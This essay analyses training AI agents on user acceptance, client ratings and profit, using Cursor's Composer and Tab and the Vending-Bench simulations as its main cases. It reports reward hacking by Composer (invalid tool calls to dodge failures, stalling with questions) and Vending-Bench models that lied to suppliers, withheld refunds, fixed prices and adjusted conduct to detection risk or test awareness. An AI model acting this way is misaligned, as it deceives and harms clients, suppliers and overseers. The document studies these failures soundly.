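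A labor platform offers an unusually wide variety of jobs, which is normally an advantage for training. But *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during training, which predicts that variety can also favor reward-seeking. This is because, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, as reward-seeking does.

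Suppose an agent trains on 10,000 jobs. If they are all logo designs, a trick that impresses logo clients could help on every job, and so could the general habit of working out what the client will reward. If the jobs are spread evenly over 100 types of work, the logo trick can help on only 100 of them, while the general habit can still help on all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

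Traits can also spread without affecting the reward themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change under selection. For a trait that appears in a share p of attempts, a simple version is

change in p ∝ p · (1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

A trait can spread through training even if it didn't cause the higher reward. If the attempts that please clients also happen to contain overconfident progress reports, training will make such reports more common. In the toy-model experiment, traits that accompanied higher reward became more common even though the reward didn't depend on them. A trait that never appeared couldn't spread, as the formula implies when p is zero.

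These models can explain why reward-seeking might grow, but not how much of it would develop on a real platform. They also leave out benefits of variety, such as teaching an agent more kinds of honest work.

### When the client is both user and grader

In the study of o3, the grader was separate from the users, and its criteria could differ from what they wanted. On a labor platform, the client who uses the work also rates it, so an agent that tries to please its grader would have good reason to follow the client's preferences, including ones that no automated test measures. This should prevent some failures, such as code that passes every test but doesn't do what the client asked for.

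Making the client the grader removes the conflict between two people's wishes, but it doesn't prevent the failures in the booking and shopping experiments. In those experiments the user was already the grader, and users rated the assistant before they knew what it had done. A client's first impression can still conflict with the same client's later interests.

A labor platform makes the problem worse in one way, because the agent knows exactly who will rate it and can study that client first. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will grade its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. By the formula above, a trick that works on 2% of graders is worth using on all of them only if it gains a lot, but it is worth using on any client the agent can identify as susceptible.

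Automatic payment release and scoring formulas like Upwork's also affect the reward, so an agent that seeks reward would have reason to consider these rules as well as the client. If a client asks for help after the last payment and rating are final, answering would earn the agent no further reward from that job.

An expert who inspects a random sample of jobs, as suggested earlier, would be a second grader whom the agent doesn't know. The expert should also see the log of the agent's commands. Drawing the sample after delivery would be best, because the agent then can't tell during the work which jobs the expert will see. A reward-seeking agent might then work carefully on all of them. But the expert would still have to recognize subtle steering, which the filter in the booking experiment often missed even when its input contained the error.

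## A coding agent trained on whether users keep its edits

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has trained two of its models on how programmers respond to the models' code. This is probably the closest working example of using acceptance as a reward. Cursor is also a large business, which SpaceX acquired in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Unlike most freelance clients, Cursor's users can usually read the work they accept.

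### Learning when to suggest nothing

The older of the two models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change while they type. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

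0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A developer can set any threshold this way. With a reward A for acceptance and a penalty B for rejection, a suggestion pays when p is above B / (A + B). Cursor's real reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

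The training uses a policy gradient, a method that estimates how to change the model's parameters to raise its average reward J:

∇J = average of [R · ∇ log P(action | code)]

Here R is the reward, and P(action | code) is the probability that the model takes an action, such as showing a particular suggestion, given the programmer's code. This is the update rule from the first section without the baseline b. If programmers accept 10 out of 100 suggestions of some kind, the rewards add up to 10 × 0.75 − 90 × 0.25 = −15, and training makes such suggestions less probable. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so the update never reinforces it directly, but it still becomes more probable because the probabilities of all options must add up to one.

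The formula holds only if the actions come from the model being updated. Suppose the old version made a certain suggestion 1% of the time and the new version makes it 20%. In 10,000 old requests, about 100 examples would have to represent 2,000, and a few unusual reactions could distort the result. Cursor avoids this by giving each new version to users and collecting their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per update.

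The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Almost all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

### What the acceptance rate misses

The acceptance rate can also rise while the model becomes less useful. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used data from 535 Microsoft programmers who worked with GitHub Copilot, a similar tool, to build a filter that hid suggestions programmers were likely to reject. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, 91.3% of which programmers would have rejected. For every 100 suggestions, programmers accepted 22.5 without the filter and would have accepted about 17.9 of the 47.1 still shown with it.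 The acceptance rate rises to 38%, but a fifth of the accepted suggestions are lost. (The researchers estimate a rate of 45.6%, which they expect is too high.) Tab's results look better because the number of accepted suggestions did not fall much.

Users are also more likely to accept shorter suggestions. If each line of a ten-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being right, the first line alone is right 90% of the time and the whole suggestion only 35% of the time. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance and applied it to correct solutions of 164 Python problems, cut off at every possible length. When the prompt already contained some of the solution's code, the version the model rated most likely to be accepted stopped within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token (a word or part of one).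 The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, so some of this pattern may reflect what Copilot tended to show.

GitHub had the same problem in practice. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for acceptance, then realized that this could favor large numbers of simple, short suggestions. It therefore also optimized for the number of characters that programmers accepted and kept. An early version trained with reinforcement learning padded its code with unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for them.

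Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at the time. In a smaller data set, 21 programmers labeled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or reading documentation. Mozannar and colleagues could predict acceptance with 83.6% accuracy using these labels and 61.9% without them. A rejection may therefore mean that the programmer was busy. A rejected suggestion can also still give the programmer a useful idea.

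### A new version every five hours

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands. Developers usually train coding agents on simulated tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they wanted real users because a computer can be simulated very realistically, but a person is much harder to simulate well.

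Each round begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. Cursor releases the new version if it passes a set of tests, including the company's benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything. The round takes about five hours. The rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch of data. Using data from older versions would raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

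In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. Cursor didn't publish the starting levels or the uncertainty of these figures. The tests also measured user reactions much like the ones the training rewards. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

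Detecting changes this small takes a lot of data. If users kept 70% of edits before and 71.6% afterward, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 12,700 edits for each version. Comparing two versions of a freelance agent would therefore take about 25,400 jobs, roughly what all of Upwork handles in three days. Tab receives as many requests in 11 minutes as Upwork has jobs in a year.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

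Composer's training produced two forms of reward hacking that Cursor has described, and both worked by avoiding negative feedback.

The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it.

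Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and an example with a broken command is discarded, so it earns 0. If the agent succeeds at a kind of task 30% of the time, a real attempt averages −0.4, so a broken command is the better choice. Training makes failed attempts less likely, which makes everything else more likely, including broken commands. Cursor used this mechanism deliberately to teach Tab to show no suggestion when it can't predict what the programmer will do, but in Composer it was an accident of how Cursor cleaned its data.

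Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken commands as negative examples. In the example, a broken command would then earn −1, so an attempt with any chance of success would be better.

Freelance contracts that end without a rating leave the same kind of gap, so an agent can raise its Upwork score by canceling bad jobs in time. Cursor's fix would be harder to apply there. A coding agent almost never has a good reason to issue a broken command, but a freelance agent may have good reasons to leave a contract, for example if the client wants fake reviews. If every cancellation counted as a failure, training would push the agent to finish such jobs. If cancellations with an acceptable reason were exempt, the agent could learn to produce acceptable reasons. Counting clients who don't respond as dissatisfied would also be wrong, but ignoring them brings back non-response bias.

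The second hack was subtler: Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged it from asking more questions. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize that share, but it hasn't published the new formula.

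One possible correction is to charge a small cost c for each question and count an unfinished task as a failure. If the agent's chance of success is s now and s′ after an answer, asking pays when

2(s′ − s) > c

with rewards of +1 and −1 as before. With a cost of 0.1, a question that raises the chance of success from 40% to 80% is worth asking, and one that raises it to 42% isn't. The developer would have to connect the final result to the earlier question, which is easy within one session but harder on a job that lasts weeks.

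A freelance agent could use questions in the same way. It might ask a pastry shop owner about color schemes, product categories and delivery zones until the owner gives up and closes the contract. If the owner has paid nothing and leaves no feedback, the agent's record won't include the failure. Each question would look reasonable on its own, so a reviewer would probably need to compare how often different agents ask questions and how often their contracts end early.

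### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live users increases the risk of reward hacking, since the agent can exploit every step from data collection to reward calculation. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack can alert developers to a problem.

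Their argument holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want," in which case a higher reward means a better model by definition. In both of the hacks they describe, it didn't. Users who got broken commands or needless questions may well have been annoyed, but the reward didn't reflect that. Cursor found the needless questions through monitoring, not through the reward. A user's complaint can correct the agent only if it affects the reward or reaches an engineer who can change the reward.

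Cheating in simulated tasks can be detected too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company removed a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API (the interface to someone else's software). Cursor found these shortcuts with AI tools that monitor the model's work. Cursor's argument still partly holds, because these shortcuts are mostly a problem in artificial tasks, and a real user who had lost a function would be glad to have it recovered from a cache.

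For other shortcuts, the argument depends on how often users notice them. Suppose an agent can either try to fix a bug, which works 70% of the time, or hide the error message, which looks like a fix unless the user notices. With rewards of +1 and −1, honest attempts average 0.4. If the user notices the hidden error with probability q before the reward is final, hiding it averages

1 − 2q

which is higher than 0.4 whenever q is below 30%. A programmer who notices half the time would teach the agent to fix bugs. A client who notices 3% of the time, as in the earlier example of the security flaw, would teach it to hide them.

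Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two signals that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around its models. The first, the "Keep Rate," is the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's project after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's next messages to judge whether the user is satisfied. It counts a user who moves on to the next feature as satisfied and one who pastes in an error report as dissatisfied.

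Both signals are more informative than a click on "accept," but they still depend on what users notice. A user who moves on may not have read the code, and a security flaw can stay in a project for years because nobody has found it. Users may also remove good code because their plans changed. A labor platform could similarly check whether a client still uses a website six months later, but an agent could exploit this signal, as it could exploit repeat business, by making its work hard to replace.

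Programmers may be checking agents' code less. In *The Pulse*, Gergely interprets Cursor's usage data as showing that the share of developers who no longer personally check the agent's code rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. The data seem to concern agents that save changes without a manual step, so some of those developers may review the code later. But if people check less because the agents have improved, whether they keep an edit becomes a weaker signal just as the remaining mistakes get harder to see.

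### From single edits to finished jobs

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. This makes it practical to train on fresh data, and the user can often tell which edit caused a problem. A freelance job that takes a week and has a 14-day review would give feedback after three weeks. An agent updated once per job on that schedule could have about 17 updates a year, compared with as many as 1,750 at Composer's pace.

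Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before returning to the user. Feedback would then be less frequent but "crisper," since the user would judge a complete result. That seems plausible for a programmer who can run the finished program, but less so for a pastry shop owner, because a larger job gives the agent more places to leave hidden flaws.

Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which steps led to a good or bad result. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects its final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added feedback at specific steps. The training software inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. A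 client's complaint that the checkout fails on phones could guide an agent in the same way if someone can trace the failure to the step that caused it, but the method can't correct a flaw that nobody has reported.

Cursor has also published figures on larger tasks done by agents that run on its servers. In June 2026, about a third of conversations with only one user message led to a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a project. For conversations with 12 or more turns, the share was more than four fifths. The share of those proposals that users merged fell from 67% to 59%.

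Longer conversations therefore have a lower merge rate if a developer counts only proposals, but a higher one if the developer counts all conversations. About 22% of the one-turn conversations ended in merged code, compared with at least 47% of the long ones. This doesn't prove that longer conversations cause better results, because people may persist with tasks that matter more to them. But an agent rewarded for the share of its proposals that are merged could learn to propose code only when confident, much as the coding agent learned to avoid risky edits. Dividing merges by all conversations would remove the benefit of withholding proposals, as Nosko and Tadelis's measure did for unrated sales on eBay. It would also count conversations in which the user only wanted an answer as failures, so the developer would first have to work out what each user had asked for.

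## Agents told to make as much money as possible

Kept edits and five-star ratings are only rough signs of good work, so a developer who distrusts them could instead reward an agent for its profit, which can be measured exactly. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, has run dozens of models through a simulated business in which the final balance is the only score. It told the models to maximize profit but didn't train them on it. The results suggest what a capable agent might do for money and who would be worse off.

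### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. The model must pay a $2 daily fee for the machine and goes out of business if it misses more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, and even reliable ones can deliver late or close down. Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand a refund.

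Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximize the money in its account at the end of the year, and that nothing else would count.

Andon Labs lists price, weather, season and day of the week among the factors that affect simulated sales, but not the treatment of earlier customers. If that treatment has no effect, a model that pays a $3.50 refund ends the year with $3.50 less. The owner of a real machine could lose future sales by refusing. If refusing has a 50% chance of driving away a regular who brings in $1 of profit a week, the expected loss equals the refund after seven weeks.

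In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

### The results from February to July 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February with an average balance of $8,018, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478. Inc. reports that Claude offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it. It also lied to suppliers about buying exclusively from them. Futurism reports that in the Arena, Claude got rivals to fix the price of water at $3 and steered them toward expensive suppliers.

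The next Claude models didn't follow a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8, which still fixed prices but did so less often. It also earned much less than earlier Opus models, mostly for reasons that have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent suppliers about 30 times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, left its machine mostly empty and charged too much. It did better when Andon Labs set it to reason less, possibly because long reasoning filled its working memory and made it forget things sooner.

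Opus 4.8 may have paid suppliers more because it was honest. Opus 4.7, which Andon Labs had caught deceiving others, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

In June, Claude Fable 5 went back to lying to suppliers about competing quotes. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock in order to control the rival's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other business simulations Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models colluded equally often, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices, and it finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5, which never did.

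Claude Opus 5 followed in July and averaged $11,182 on its own, then a record. It ignored most refund requests, broke 11 agreements, and proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, so the company's tests were a poor guide to how the model would run this business.

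Some news reports got the winner wrong. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives $11,182 as the result of a competition, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists it as Opus 5's average when running a vending machine alone. GPT-5.6 Sol won the July Arena round with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

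### Newer models, and whether misconduct paid

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models in September. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This excludes honest mistakes but probably also misses some lies. The table gives each model's average balance when running a machine alone, and what Andon Labs reported about its conduct there and in the Arena.

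| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Fixed prices, ignored most refund requests |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing about 30 times |
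| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, withheld a promised refund, fixed prices |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers, never accepted price-fixing |

Astra had the highest balance and never lied, so misconduct wasn't necessary for a high score. Its lead over Opus 5 was $4,333, more than the two models' margins of error combined. By one estimate, refusing refunds was worth at most about $424 a run, which is less than 4% of Opus 5's balance and about a tenth of its gap to Astra.

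Lying to suppliers could be worth more than refusing refunds. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. At 35 cents per soda, the savings on about 1,200 sodas would equal a year of refused refunds. Andon Labs also names buying at good prices as one of two things the best models have in common. A better negotiator might have got $1.00 without lying, but Opus 5.5's first supplier had refused to give it that price.

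Comparing different models can't show how much the lies added to earnings, because the models also differ in how well they plan, negotiate and keep their machines stocked. GPT-6 Sol lied and earned almost as much as Astra, but it might have earned just as much without lying. A better test would be to run the same model many times, with and without a rule against deception.

The balance also excludes what the operator pays for the model, which is $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

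### A cartel and its breakup

Andon Labs had cited GPT models before GPT-6 Sol as an example of good results without misconduct, but one episode from the July Arena round doesn't fit that description. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) reports that the models were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

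Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it to management, because it considered the move competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the price of $2.14, Sol reported Opus 5 and demanded a fine or disqualification. The models could email management, but every report got the same reply, that action might or might not follow, and management never intervened.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them and customers always choose the cheapest. If everyone keeps to $2.15, each machine earns

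10 × ($2.15 − $1.50) = $6.50

a day. A model that undercuts the others sells all 30 bottles on the first day and earns

30 × ($2.14 − $1.50) = $19.20

Once its rivals match its price, the model earns $6.40 a day. Breaking the agreement gains it $12.70 at once and costs it 10 cents a day afterward, so it stays ahead for about four months. If the rivals started a price war at $1.55 instead, the model would earn only 50 cents a day and lose its gain within three days.

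A fine of $13 would also remove the gain, but it would protect an agreement that makes customers pay more. Management would do better to fine the models for fixing prices instead. A count of broken agreements is also a poor measure of harm, because breaking a promise to a supplier hurts the supplier, while breaking a cartel can help customers.

Opus 4.8 explicitly weighed the risk of punishment. Before joining one cartel, it considered whether anyone could report it, noted that the rules didn't seem to forbid coordinating prices, and went ahead. Another time, it turned down a similar deal as risky and probably against the rules. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on ethical grounds. Fable 5 lied and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that it drew the line based on how easily someone could detect an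 act rather than how much harm the act would do.

If that is right, such models would behave honestly in a marketplace only where the marketplace checks. Management's lack of response may also have worked as permission, as the accepted cheats did in Vaid's experiments.

### Harm that no client rating records

Refused refunds would probably be less of a problem on a labor platform, because a client who is refused a refund can leave a bad rating, which suppliers and rivals can't do.

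Suppose an agent is building a $500 website and needs hosting, which costs $100. It invents a $70 quote from another company, and the host matches it. The agent takes $10 off the client's bill and keeps the other $20, so the host loses $30. The client gets the same website for less and gives five stars. The agent's profit rises, and every marketplace signal is as good as before or better.

Price-fixing harms the client directly, but the client may still be satisfied. If three agents would each do a job for $300 but agree not to bid below $500, the client pays $200 too much and never sees a lower bid. The platform records an accepted job, a larger payment and perhaps a perfect rating. It could compare bids across many jobs to look for cartels, but it earns more when prices are high if its fee is a percentage of the price.

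A developer who can read the agent's emails is better able to catch false claims. Opus 5.5's invented price was easy to expose because its purchase records contained the real one. Software could compare each claim about a past price with those records and subtract from the reward any savings gained through a false claim. This would work less well for claims about an agent's intentions, such as a promise to buy exclusively from one supplier.

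### Instructions, training and simulated customers

Andon Labs' agents were told to make a profit and given no other goal, so their conduct is weak evidence of how often they would lie for an ordinary client. An agent trained on profit could behave worse, because training would reinforce whatever made money, even if the agent was told to be honest.

It might still learn some of these tricks slowly. If final balances vary by about $2,000 from one run to the next, detecting a $424 advantage with the earlier sample-size formula takes

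n = 7.85 · 2 · 2,000² / 424² ≈ 350

simulated years with refunds and as many without. But if the developer rewarded each day's profit instead of the final balance, a refusal would pay off on the same day and the agent could learn it much faster.

The models also often knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway." This suggests that some of the misconduct would disappear with real customers. But knowing about the simulation can also make a model behave better, as when Opus 4.8 thought about what punishments the designers might have programmed.

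By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had recognized the test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled from the benchmark's research paper that every product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it came 12th. A low score from such a model could reflect its suspicion more than its ability to run a business.

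### Real vending machines

Andon Labs based the simulation's difficult suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests on its experience with real machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven of these machines, which used six different models and had sold over $14,000 worth of goods to more than 500 people. The company monitors the agents running them for deception, attempts to gain power, and more specific problems such as scamming customers.

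The early real machines had similar instructions. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the prompt for a shop in Anthropic's office, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. One of the best-known failures happened in a newspaper's offices, where an agent with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up in financial ruin for reasons unrelated to greed. That agent was weaker than the 2026 models and dealt with real people, so its failure doesn't show how Opus 5 would treat the same customers.

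Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs now has agents running whole shops and cafés. In one café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. Hiring involves more people whose treatment the sales figures don't reflect. The café may still make money if the agent rejects a good applicant for a bad reason.

### A labor market that pays for performance

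Linking pay to performance can also help clients. In the simulated freelance market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, where agents could spend a round training instead of bidding, clients' benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66 when the market linked pay to performance.

The labor market simulation directly measured performance, which reflected what clients received, so an agent couldn't raise its pay by flattering a client or hiding a flaw. Vending-Bench also measures its score exactly, but the vending machine's balance leaves out what happens to suppliers and to customers who want refunds.

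Suppose a job pays $100 times the quality of the work, which is scored from 0 to 1. An agent can raise its quality from 0.4 to 0.7 by spending a round on training instead of work. It then earns $30 more on every job, and the client gets better work. On a real platform, the payment would depend on the quality the client perceives. If the client notices only half of the improvement, the training adds $15 per job. A confident delivery message that makes work of quality 0.4 look like 0.7 adds the full $30, and the agent can write it without giving up a round of work.

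## Paid freelance jobs as tests of AI agents

A real platform can't measure an agent's performance directly, as the simulated labor market could. Researchers have tried to work around this by giving agents real freelance jobs and replacing the client's verdict with software tests, a panel of judges or an expert's checklist. A developer who doesn't want to train on client ratings could still use these methods to check how reliable the ratings are.

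### Where the jobs came from and who judges them

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino, Wang and colleagues released in February 2025, is a benchmark made up of software jobs from Upwork. It has over 1,400 tasks with total payouts of $1 million, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), which presents a later benchmark modeled on SWE-Lancer. In a typical task, the agent receives a program's code and a description of a bug to fix. End-to-end tests then operate the revised program as a user would. If the code passes, the agent "earns" what the client paid the original freelancer. In other tasks, the agent chooses between freelancers' proposals, and the benchmark compares its choice with the company manager's.

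The Remote Labor Index covers much more than software. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI assembled its 240 projects, which include architectural plans, animations and sound effects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They paid 358 freelancers hired on Upwork an average of $41 per project for old work samples, along with the client's brief and files, and added some projects from elsewhere. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. A separate score adds up the prices of those projects.

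Upwork's benchmark, UpBench, uses 322 jobs from the platform. For each job, an expert freelancer turns the client's post into a rubric, a list of 5 to 20 criteria, each labeled as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An expert then grades the agent's work against the rubric, and the job counts as complete only if the work passes every critical and important criterion. Upwork's Human+Agent Productivity Index, published with UpBench in November 2025, compares what agents complete alone with what they complete after feedback from an expert. Job prices are used only for a secondary measure, the total value of the completed jobs.

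### Scores at launch and in 2026

When SWE-Lancer launched, the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000 of the $1 million available. That result is almost two years old and doesn't show how well current coding agents would perform.

When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation.

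Better models explain only part of this rise. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticized their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, partly because it costs more to run. Its lead of about 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be luck, but Opus 4.8's lead of five projects over GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

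Yi and colleagues tested three models from 2025 on UpBench:

| Model | Completed alone | Completed after expert feedback on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

They didn't let the agents retry without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from having a second chance.

GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the jobs on UpBench but only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The two benchmarks had different tools and judges, but their jobs were also very different.

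### What the selection leaves out

Upwork left out unfinished and unpaid jobs and kept only simple, well-defined ones from the segment that makes up less than 6% of the platform's sales. Even if the sample represented that segment perfectly, a completion rate of 39.8% would amount to only about 2.4% of sales, and the benchmark wouldn't cover the other 94%. Yi and colleagues say they chose jobs for feasibility and didn't try to match the mix of work on the platform.

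The experts also removed jobs that would have required substantial follow-up questions or access to the client's accounts. But finding out what the client needs is often a large part of the work. An agent can therefore do well on UpBench even if it would never ask a real client a useful question, or would ask many useless ones. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this skill either, since its standard prompt tells agents not to ask questions.

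Mazeika and colleagues narrowed Upwork's 64 categories of work to 23. Their projects take a human 28.9 hours on average, which matches a random sample of Upwork jobs. But they excluded work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that judges couldn't view in a web browser, such as back-end development (building the parts of a website that users don't see). These are some of the jobs where a client is most likely to approve bad work, so the benchmark can't measure how often agents would get bad work approved.

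Some design choices lower the scores instead. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of the projects. The professional work that sets the standard may also be better than average, because freelancers supplied their own samples and probably picked good ones. A real client might accept a slightly worse logo for $2 instead of $200, but the judges consider only whether the work is as good as the professional's.

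UpBench doesn't compare the agents' work with what the original freelancers delivered. Its experts didn't see the freelancers' work, and Yi and colleagues report no completion rate for them. Some of that work might have failed the rubric even though the clients paid for it.

SWE-Lancer is narrow in another way because its tasks all come from one company, Expensify, which makes expense-tracking software. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They expect progress on these tests to accompany real usefulness, but caution that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can take over whole professions. A filter for small jobs may also exclude the most valuable new work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects on the platform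 have larger budgets and take more hours.

### What each judge costs

Software tests are expensive to write but cost almost nothing to run. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that each task in the company's coding benchmark took 40 hours of effort, or $2,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. A developer can then test any number of agents on that task. Cognition claims 81% fewer false positives than an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. For example, if SWE-Bench Pro's tests wrongly accepted 10% of bad solutions, FrontierCode's would accept about 2%.

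When humans judge the work, most of the cost comes from their reviews. A review on the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average, so three reviews of one project would take about 34 minutes and cost $28.50 at the same wage. Judging one agent on all 240 projects would take up to 137 hours. The agents' work cost an average of $2.34 per project when the benchmark launched, so judging it was probably about 12 times as expensive as producing it.

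UpBench requires an expert to write the rubric and then apply it to every submission. To keep grading quick, Upwork asks for criteria that take no more than a minute or two to check.

### How much the judges agree

Running the same test on the same code should give the same result every time, but that result can still be wrong.

Judges on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, which is less impressive than it looks. Almost all the work they saw was bad. If two judges each passed 3% of it at random, they would agree in

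0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94.2%

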